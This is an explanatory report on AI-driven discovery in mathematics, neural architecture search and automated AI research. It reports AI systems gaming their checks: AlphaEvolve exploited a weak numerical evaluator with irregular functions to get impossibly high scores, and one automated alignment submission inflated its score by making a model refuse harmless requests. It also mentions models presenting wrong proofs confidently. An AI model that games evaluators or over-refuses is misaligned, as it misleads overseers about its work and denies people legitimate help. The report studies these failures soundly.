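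Its best result of this kind concerned Kakeya sets. Take a prime number p and an arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1. There are p³ points (x, y, z) in this small world, and a Kakeya set is a collection of them that contains a complete line in every direction. The goal is to use as few points as possible. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's set consists mainly of the points for which

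y + x² + g + z and y + x² + g − z

are both squares, where g = (p − 1)/4. About half the numbers in this arithmetic are squares, so the two conditions leave about a quarter of the points.

People can also see why the set contains the lines. Along a line, x, y and z change at constant rates, so both expressions are quadratics. If x changes along the line, one can complete the square, as in school algebra, to choose a starting point that makes both quadratics perfect squares. Extra points in the plane x = 0 supply lines in the remaining directions.

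The whole set has p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, or 53 out of 125 when p is 5. The best earlier bound had the same two leading terms, so the improvement is slight. Google's Deep Think, a reasoning model, proved that the construction works and derived the formula for its size. Another program, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into code for the proof checker Lean.

In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They found that outside a three-dimensional slice, AlphaEvolve's construction was identical to one in an existing paper, apart from trivial changes of variable. They had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve that paper, though its language models could have seen it in training. By this report's definitions, the construction is a refinement.

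For a related object, the Nikodym set, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction using complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The researchers understood enough of it to substitute simpler surfaces and add some probabilistic ideas. Their construction beat both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously known, and Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

### Hints and loopholes

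People also influenced what AlphaEvolve found. In one experiment, researchers asked it for two-dimensional Nikodym sets in a space of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found sets that left out the full amount.

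AlphaEvolve needed more help with other problems. One is to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Sets are scored by the square of their size divided by n, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. It then reached 2.6390. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. They conclude that it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to find, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

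AlphaEvolve also exploited weaknesses in evaluators, a behavior the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon". In their first problem, the evaluator estimated an integral numerically from a limited number of sample points. Such an estimate can be badly wrong if the function varies wildly between those points, and AlphaEvolve repeatedly proposed highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. The researchers had not thought to rule this out, but it was easy to explain once they had seen it. In hindsight, they would have allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed size.

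### Discoveries that were already in the literature

General language models can write a complete proof in words, so they can work on problems that have no numerical score. A proof is supposed to explain why something is true, which should make it easier to understand than a list of coordinates. But someone has to check that the proof is correct and new.

In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports the explanation of Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing these problems, that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which is useful for a researcher, but none of the ten solutions was new.

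Models have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits several versions of GPT-5 with resolving many of them. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results from a model called Astra, each with a Lean version. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, lists all ten, including solutions to Erdős problems 146, 180 and 183.

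A list of solved problems does not show whether the ideas were new. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, provided some indirect evidence by reproducing about half of Astra's results within a day using a model that was already public. Marcus suggests in *Two critical updates re* that the real advance may have been identifying which open problems suit this kind of search. Alpöge's reproduction makes it unlikely that the proofs depended on an approach unique to Astra. However, he knew which problems Astra had solved, and the Nikodym experiment shows how much a program can gain from learning that something is possible.

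### What a checked proof leaves open

Models can present wrong proofs as confidently as right ones. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posed First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two passed expert review.

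On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unnamed model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

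A Lean certificate means that a computer has checked every step from the assumptions to the conclusion. It does not guarantee that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release as a whole. It also does not guarantee that the paper contains the same argument as the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

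The results without certificates are much less secure. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University and a critic of the release, writes in *Slopocalypse* that some of the proofs are wrong. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that mathematicians also found nonsensical explanations in the manuscripts and some results that others had already proved. Claims about how the model worked are even harder to check. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that, until others can use the model, people should treat the claim that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified.

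### Known techniques or new ideas

Some of the results surprised experts because of what they proved, though a surprising theorem can have a fairly conventional proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, mentions a result about building quantum computations that is the opposite of what he and most of his colleagues had expected.

The most celebrated result in the October release seems to be an example. The positions of the Riemann zeta function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros whose positions are undecided lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all exactly in the middle. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region at the edge of the strip that gets thinner as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros have a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules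 them out of an eighth of the strip on each side.

This is also one of the better-verified results. It has a Lean certificate, and its nine-line formal statement uses the standard definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended claim. The number theorist Frank Calegari called it something that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH", meaning the full hypothesis. Yet its methods look much less foreign. Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page paper proves a new sieve, a tool for separating out numbers such as primes, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which would make the proof a refinement of earlier work.

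A proof can also be beyond human reach mainly because it takes so much work. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five outside physicists confirmed in November that the Lean code addressed the right problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the code is about a million lines long and comes with a written proof of 1,147 pages, which the committee does "not claim to fully understand". The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's very complicated programme, and believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

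In November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, obtained with Anthropic's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, relays a newspaper report that researchers have verified the proof. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures people had built. The number theorist Dongryul Kim was less comfortable with OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which links geometry and algebra. That proof saved him technical trouble in his own work, but nobody had verified it, and he did not know whether anyone understood it.

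The sources of the ideas can be hard to trace. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that, for a later release, OpenAI asked outside experts to write explanations and to credit the researchers and techniques its models had drawn on.

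The October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains the best candidate for an idea that fits no human category. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had tried for many years to prove it. The proof uses a code, which in this field means a redundant way to write down a proposed solution so that a test can catch errors by checking a few places. Experts had worked with several such codes, but Moshkovitz wrote that this one was "completely new" and "bizarre", neither the long code nor the short code but "some alien craziness".

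The proof has a Lean certificate, so it is probably correct. If other specialists agree with Moshkovitz about the code, the proof is different in kind. It is too early to call it opaque, because she wrote these messages on the night of the release. She also complained that the paper cited irrelevant work, scattered its key claims throughout, and was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked Astra to state the properties of one component, it had to assemble them from different parts of the paper, so some of the difficulty comes from the writing rather than the idea. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code. If someone finds one, people could understand why the conjecture is true without understanding the machine's proof.

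## How much of neural architecture search was designed by people

AlphaEvolve did better when people gave it hints, but the hints' share of a mathematical result is hard to measure. The human share is easier to measure in neural architecture search, where a program chooses a neural network's layers and how they connect. The program can choose only from a search space that people defined. If nearly every network in that space is good, even a poor search will return a good one, and most of the credit belongs to the people who defined the space.

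Researchers can measure what the search added by comparing the accuracy of the network it found with that of networks drawn at random from the same space and trained in the same way. Several groups did this in 2019 and found that the search added surprisingly little.

### The first large search

At Google Brain, Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Most layers in an image network are convolutions, which slide small filters across the image and combine the numbers under each filter at every position. The search worked like this:

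1. The controller writes a network as a list of choices. For each layer it picks a filter height and width (1, 3, 5 or 7), a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers feed into it.
2. A computer builds the network and trains it for 50 passes through the training images.
3. The network's accuracy on 5,000 other images determines the controller's reward, R.
4. The controller adjusts its own weights in the direction Σ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) × (R − b), where aₜ is its choice at step t and b is a running average of past rewards. Choices that led to better networks than usual become more likely.

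Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks this way, up to 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. They had decided beforehand that every layer would be a convolution followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They also set the networks' depth, starting at six layers and adding two after every 1,600 networks. The controller could add skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers, but human designers had already made these standard.

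The simplest search produced a 15-layer network that misclassified 5.50% of the test images. Without its skip connections, the error rose to 7.97%. But when Zoph and Le replaced the controller's pattern of connections with a simple rule, connecting every layer to every other, the error was 5.56%, only 0.06 percentage points higher than with the controller's pattern.

The main result needed more human help. Zoph and Le inserted two layers that shrink the image, had the controller design 13 blocks of three layers each, and reached an error of 4.47%. They then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which reduced the error to 3.65%. The network needed this widening to beat the human-designed DenseNet they compared it with, which had an error of 3.74%. A later DenseNet had an error of 3.46%, but Zoph and Le don't consider it an exact comparison because it used a parameter-saving trick that their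 network lacked.

The controller did better on language. It designed a recurrent cell, a module that reads text one word at a time, for a test on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The test measures perplexity, the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average, so lower is better. The new cell scored 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. The controller tried 15,000 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ cells in the search space. The best one it found began with much the same steps as the LSTM, the standard human design.

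### The NASNet cell

The first search used 800 processors for 28 days, or 22,400 processor-days. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) used only 2,000. (Its footnote labels both totals as hours, but multiplying processors by days gives processor-days.) Most of the reduction came from having people decide more of the network's design in advance.

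The researchers laid out the network as a stack of copies of two modules, called cells, and set the number of cells and filters. A normal cell keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. The controller designed only the inside of each cell, which had five blocks. For each block it chose two inputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to add the results or place them side by side. The researchers had picked the 13 available operations "based on their prevalence in the CNN [convolutional neural network] literature".

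*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, puts the size of this space at 10³⁵ architectures, but also says that spaces made of cells make highly novel architectures difficult to find. Such a large space can still limit novelty because all 10³⁵ networks combine the same 13 familiar operations inside the same frame. An expert in 2017 had practically no chance of predicting the exact cell that won but could have listed every part it might contain, so the cell is a refinement by the definitions used here.

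On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the biggest NASNet classified 82.7% correctly. This was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design and level with an unpublished one that needed nearly twice as much computation. A version small enough for phones reached 74.0%, about three points above comparable human designs. Some of this accuracy came from a training technique that the researchers invented during the project, which switches off random paths in the network more and more often as training goes on. They report that it significantly improved the results.

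Zoph and colleagues also ran a random search. After short training runs, the controller's best network was more than one percentage point better than the best random one. They noted that the gap was smaller than in the first study and took this as a sign that they had constructed the search space well.

### Random networks from the same space

Later methods reduced the computation to a few processor-days by sharing weights among candidate architectures. They train one large network that contains every option in the search space. Each candidate is a path through this network and uses its weights, so the search can quickly estimate how good it is without training it separately. The best-known of these methods were ENAS, which still used a controller, and DARTS, which gave every option an adjustable strength and tuned those strengths by gradient descent.

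Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that the evidence for these methods relied on comparisons with weak baselines. The ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random network. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search, using about as much computing as DARTS. One trained hundreds of random networks briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. The other used weight sharing but picked its candidates at random.

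| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random choice with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| Random choice with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random baseline from the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% |

Random choice with weight sharing was slightly better than DARTS on one test and slightly worse on the other. Luck affected the results, since a second run on Penn Treebank gave 56.5 and six runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.92%. A human-designed LSTM variant had already reached 54.4 on Penn Treebank, better than anything in the table. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 search papers from leading conferences and could not have reproduced any of them exactly, because each left out code, random seeds or details of tuning.

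In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) used a baseline that was even easier to beat, the average random network. They ran eight search methods on five image datasets and calculated each method's relative improvement, 100 × (accuracy of searched networks − accuracy of random networks) / accuracy of random networks. The searched networks were less accurate in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The average improvement over all 40 works out at about 0.14%.

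They then trained 214 random networks from the space that DARTS searches. The worst classified 96.18% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the best 97.56%, so even a perfect search could not have gained much. Replacing the available operations with deliberately poor ones lowered the average by only 0.18 points, while better training methods raised accuracy by more than three. Most of the performance came from the frame and the training recipe, which people had designed.

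A narrow search space explains why random networks do well, but the search methods might also be bad at finding the best networks in it. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, found evidence of both problems. In the standard space for recurrent cells, ENAS averaged a perplexity of 59.9, slightly better than the 60.1 averaged by single random cells, while DARTS (60.6) and NAO (62.0) did worse. On CIFAR-10 all three methods beat random choice, but by less than half a percentage point.

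Yu and colleagues then built a space of only 32 recurrent cells and trained each one ten times to establish the correct ranking. They compared it with the ranking from weight sharing using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The result was −0.004 for the recurrent cells and 0.195 for a space of image networks, so these searches had relied on an evaluation method that barely separated good networks from bad ones. When Yu and colleagues trained the image networks separately, the searches beat random choice by a significant margin.

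### Networks that nobody wired

In all these experiments, people had decided which connections were possible. In the NASNet space, for example, every block has exactly two inputs. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* (Xie, Kirillov and colleagues, 2019) dropped such rules and took the wiring from random graphs that mathematicians had studied for decades. In the best version, 32 nodes are arranged in a ring, each connected to its nearest neighbours, and most of the connections are then randomly rewired. Every node performs the same convolution.

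These networks averaged 79.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for ResNet-50, a standard human design that needs about the same computation. At sizes suited to phones, they averaged 74.7%, compared with 74.0% for the best NASNet and 75.7% for the best network from an evolutionary search. Xie and colleagues did not select their best networks, and doing so would have made little difference, since networks from one generator usually differed by only a few tenths of a point.

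The choice of generator mattered more. In another kind of random graph, new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections. Its worst setting averaged about three points lower than the ring's best. Xie and colleagues concluded that human design had moved from individual networks to the generators that produce them, and that machine learning had therefore not been automated.

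### When search beats random choice

The strongest reply came from Google. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that the negative results came mostly from small image sets and narrow search spaces, and that some might only show that search methods are hard to tune. They built a more careful weight-sharing method, TuNAS, and compared it with random search on ImageNet, requiring the networks from both to run within the same fixed time on a phone.

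| Search space | Upper bound on number of networks | Best of 20 random | Best of 250 random | TuNAS | Best known network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | 10²¹ | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | 10²⁸ | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | 10⁴³ | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

Trying twenty random networks takes about as much compute as one TuNAS search. Compared with the best of twenty, the search gained 0.9, 2.0 and 2.5 percentage points, and even against 250 random networks it gained between 0.7 and 1.7. The gains were larger in larger spaces. Repeated comparisons have since come to need little compute, because benchmarks now store the results of every network in a small space. *NATS-Bench* (2020) reports 500 runs of different search methods on three sets of images.

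But the TuNAS accuracies in the table are nearly the same in all three spaces. The gap widened mainly because the random networks got worse. The first space contains few bad networks because people had already tuned the number of filters in each layer, starting from values that an earlier search had found. In the enlarged space, the search has to choose those numbers, and TuNAS found good ones by itself. This saved people a tedious job, but the resulting network was hardly better than the best one already known.

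### Starting from basic mathematics

People can show that a search doesn't depend on human ideas only by removing those ideas from the search space. Real, Liang and colleagues at Google went furthest in removing them in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Each candidate was a short program with one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction, and one to learn from each example. Its instructions came from 65 simple mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, with no ready-made layers or training method. An evolutionary search looked for the programs that learned best to tell two classes of small images apart.

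Random search is nearly useless here, because acceptable programs can be as rare as one in 10¹² even for very simple tasks. Evolution found a linear model, then gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, and then a two-layer network. It later found several refinements that people already used, such as adding noise to the inputs and averaging the weights over time. The best program classified about 84% of the images correctly, two percentage points more than a hand-designed two-layer network.

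When the researchers gave the search very little data, it found a way to inject noise that resembled dropout, a human technique for the same problem. When they shortened the training, it found that the size of each learning step should shrink over time, which people also knew. Like the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, these ideas probably reflect the problem more than human habit. People still had some influence on the search, because they supplied matrix multiplication as a single operation and divided each program into parts for predicting and learning.

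### Discoveries that fit on one line

Other searches at Google started from working human designs and tried to improve single components. Their best results are short enough to write down.

Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched for a replacement for ReLU in 2017. ReLU is max(x, 0), and the function they chose, Swish, is in its simplest form

x / (1 + e^(−x)).

Swish is close to ReLU for large positive and negative inputs, but smooth and slightly below zero in between. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the ImageNet accuracy of a phone-sized NASNet by 0.9 percentage points. Hendrycks and Gimpel had mentioned the same function in 2016, and Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya had proposed it earlier in 2017 under the name SiLU. Bender and colleagues call it "SiLU/Swish". The search found a good function by a new route, but the function was not novel by the definition used here.

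So, Mańke and colleagues (2021) searched for improvements to the Transformer, the human-designed architecture behind nearly all large language models. Their result, Primer, owes most of its advantage to two changes:

- Square the output of ReLU, which gives max(x, 0)².
- After computing the queries, keys and values, the numbers that a Transformer's attention layers use to decide which earlier words matter, blend each one with those of the two preceding positions.

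With 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard Transformer using about a quarter of the training computation. It did so by combining two existing techniques in a place where they helped. It squared the output of ReLU, and Krotov and Hopfield had already used powers of ReLU in 2016. It also blended neighbouring positions, which is an ordinary convolution.

The Lion optimiser, from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) by Chen, Liang and colleagues, changes how a network learns. An optimiser updates each weight w using the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the error grows. Lion also keeps a running average m of past gradients, and its rule is

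w ← w − η [sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw],

followed by m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g. Here η is the step size, λ sets how strongly weights shrink towards zero, and β₁ and β₂, usually 0.9 and 0.99, set how much of the past to keep. The sign function reduces the gradient to +1 or −1, so a steep slope and a gentle one cause steps of equal size. Adam, the usual human-designed optimiser, keeps a second running average to adjust the size of each step, and Lion saves that memory.

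The evolutionary search produced a longer program with redundant lines, and people cut it down to this rule. Signum, a human-designed optimiser from 2018, also takes the sign of a running average, so Lion is a refinement of an existing idea. Its behaviour can also be explained. Once a weight's magnitude exceeds 1/λ, the shrinking term λw outweighs the ±1, and the weight shrinks. Within a year, another group proved that Lion minimises the error while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ.

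Lion's developers reported that it greatly reduced the computing needed to train image models, and said that Google used it in a search advertising model. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour et al., 2023) found that Lion's advantage on language models disappeared when the standard optimiser could run its full schedule. Adam and its variants remained the usual choice, and Muon, which some large open models adopted in 2025, was designed by people.

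### What the industry kept

People have used architecture search most steadily for small image networks, where a few milliseconds matter and tuning dozens of layer sizes by hand is tedious. Google used an improved version of the search method TuNAS to design MobileNetV4 (2024), a family of networks for phones.

In language models, the most widely used component found by automated search is probably Swish. Noam Shazeer built it into a gated layer called SwiGLU in 2020, and the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models all use that layer. Since people had also proposed the function independently, they might have adopted it without the search. Human designs can be opaque too. Shazeer did not claim to understand why his gated layers worked so well, and attributed their success "to divine benevolence". Primer's squared ReLU is less widely used, but it appears in Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025.

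Companies now mostly use search to find parts to replace in language models that are already trained, because training thousands of large models from scratch would cost too much. For Jet-Nemotron (2025), Nvidia's developers took a trained Qwen model, kept its feed-forward layers fixed, and searched for the few layers that needed full attention, which takes much more computation as the text gets longer. Two were enough in the smaller version. In most of the other attention layers, they used a kind of attention that needs less computation. They had designed it themselves, and they set its dimensions with a further search. They report that the result matched comparable models in accuracy and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast.

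The search arranged parts that people had designed, so its contribution is clearer in this case than in NASNet. This line of work continued into 2026, when *Super Apriel*, a paper on getting several speeds from one trained language model, cited several older search methods. Language-model agents can also propose architectures, as in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026).

The leading open models of 2025 with published designs, including Qwen3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are all Transformers whose main features were designed by people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any part of them came from an automated search.

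## What AI systems produce when they design learning methods and AI agents

Architecture search mostly rearranged components that people had chosen in advance. A system built on a language model that writes code isn't limited to a fixed set of components, so it could in principle propose any learning method that a computer can run. Since 2025, researchers have used such systems to design network layers, training methods and the software around other AI models, which is the closest thing so far to AI designed by AI.

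### 106 designs for linear attention

Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They reported that their system, ASI-ARCH, had discovered 106 state-of-the-art neural networks, which they compared to AlphaGo's Move 37.

All 106 use linear attention. Attention in a standard Transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each word. In DeltaNet, the human design from which ASI-ARCH started, the memory is a matrix S. Each word supplies a key k and a value v, and the memory changes by the rule

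S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ.

Sk is the value the memory currently returns for that key, so v − Sk is its error, and β sets how much of the error to correct.

ASI-ARCH looks for better designs in rounds:

1. A language model takes one of the ten best designs so far, looks at four others and at ideas drawn from nearly 100 human papers, and writes the code for a new design.
2. Automatic checks reject proposals that repeat earlier ones or contain basic errors.
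3. The system trains a small network with the new design. If the program crashes, the language model has to repair it.
4. The design receives the average of three marks. Two depend on how far it beats DeltaNet in training error and on tests, and the third comes from a language model that judges, among other things, how innovative the design is.
5. Another model analyses the result, and later rounds can draw on that analysis.

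The system tried 1,773 designs in networks of about 20 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Of these, 1,350 (about three quarters) beat DeltaNet, which suggests that DeltaNet was an easy baseline at this size. The researchers then trained about 400 of the designs at 340 million parameters, counted 106 as state of the art, and trained five for longer on 15 billion tokens (word fragments).

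Those five machine-made designs averaged between 48.2% and 48.5% on eight tests. The human designs Mamba2, Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet averaged 47.8%, 47.3% and 46.5%. The best machine-made design led DeltaNet by two points, but more than half of that lead came from one test of yes-or-no questions on which DeltaNet did unusually badly. The same design led Mamba2 by only 0.7 points, and the published results don't include error ranges, so some of these leads could be partly luck.

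The five finalists keep DeltaNet's memory and add other paths beside it, such as convolutions that blend nearby words and a path that copies the input unchanged. Gates, which are learned weights, set how much each path contributes. The finalists differ mainly in their gates. One guarantees every path a minimum share, and another weights each path independently instead of dividing a fixed total among them. Convolutions and gates were already standard, so these designs are refinements.

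Liu and colleagues' own analysis fits badly with the comparison to Move 37. They had a language model trace each design idea to its most likely source. It attributed 51.7% of the ideas to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and 10.1% to neither, which they call original. Among the 106 successful designs, the original share was 6.6%. The classification is only as reliable as the model that made it.

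Other claims are also weaker than they sound. Linear attention is meant to save computation, but Liu and colleagues did not measure how fast their designs run, because that would have required writing specialised code for each one. They also did not remove parts of ASI-ARCH to see which ones mattered. They say they kept only designs that beat DeltaNet on both training error and tests, but one of the 106 designs they list, SpectralContextMixer, did worse than DeltaNet on both in the small-scale trial. Finally, they claim a scaling law for scientific discovery because the number of successful designs grew in proportion to computing time. Any search that finds designs above a fixed threshold at a steady rate would show the same growth, even if its designs never improved.

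*ASI-Evolve* (2026) also applies the approach to training data and training algorithms. It reports that 1,773 rounds of architecture search produced 105 designs that beat DeltaNet. The earlier search ran for the same number of rounds, so this is probably the same search and not an independent replication.

A newer system needed far fewer attempts. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that evaluated 63 candidates and found Context-First DeltaNet, which builds on a human design called GDN2. The new design supplements the memory matrix with a vector whose contribution, unlike the matrix's, is the same for every query. After each word, the system updates the vector first and then fits the matrix to the remaining error. The vector is something like the intercept of a straight line fitted to data, which handles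 what all the points have in common and leaves the rest to the slope. The developers report that the design beat GDN2 and two other baselines, and that it remained effective in networks of about 1.3 billion parameters.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

ASI-ARCH designs networks but does not change its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does, designed so that its improvements would also make it better at improving itself. It was inspired by Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system uses tests instead.

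The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files and run commands. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test attempts, proposes a feature, and adds it to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scores worse than its parent, because its descendants might be better.

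The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which consists of problems in real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. These gains are large, especially because the language model never changed. Results were worse when the original agent made all the modifications, and also when the system always built on the latest agent.

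The self-rewriting agent made fairly ordinary changes to itself, including better tools for editing code, ways to cope with long inputs, and a step in which it reviews proposed solutions. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of earlier work that people were already building agents with memory, self-criticism and debates between several models. The researchers had also made the first agent deliberately simple, with one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding features that a human engineer would have supplied.

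People also controlled the outer loop. The system could not change how it chose parents or maintained the archive, and Zhang and colleagues left retraining the language model to future work. Later systems relaxed some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds its own tools while working on a task.

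### Automated researchers in 2026

By 2026, companies were giving agents research problems instead of a single program to improve. In one Anthropic project, agents studied how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed human researchers.

In a second project, published in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small language models to remove ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents could choose any training method and build their own data, but could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

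For each test, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves,

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over several tests, which falls to zero if the score on any one test fails to improve. They also had to keep the model's general abilities roughly intact.

As a baseline, 28 people with experience in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers. But the people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result is stronger evidence for the value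 of running many experiments than for the quality of the agents' ideas.

For deception, the best human method and the best automated one used nearly the same idea. A small model may correctly answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but say Sydney when a user offers a tip for that answer. Both methods record what the model says without pressure, then train it to give the same answer under pressure. The human researcher concentrated the training on questions where pressure changes the model's answer. The agent instead added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements rather than contradict users in general.

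The winning method for reducing flattery also combined known techniques. It finds the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to flattery and shifts the activations the opposite way, which makes the model flatter less. It then trains the original model to imitate this modified version.

In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best-scoring data set had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public sources.

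Some high scores came from undesirable shortcuts, which people only sometimes predicted. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and had set a limit on such refusals beforehand. The designers of AlphaEvolve's first mathematical test, however, had not foreseen how the system would exploit their evaluator.

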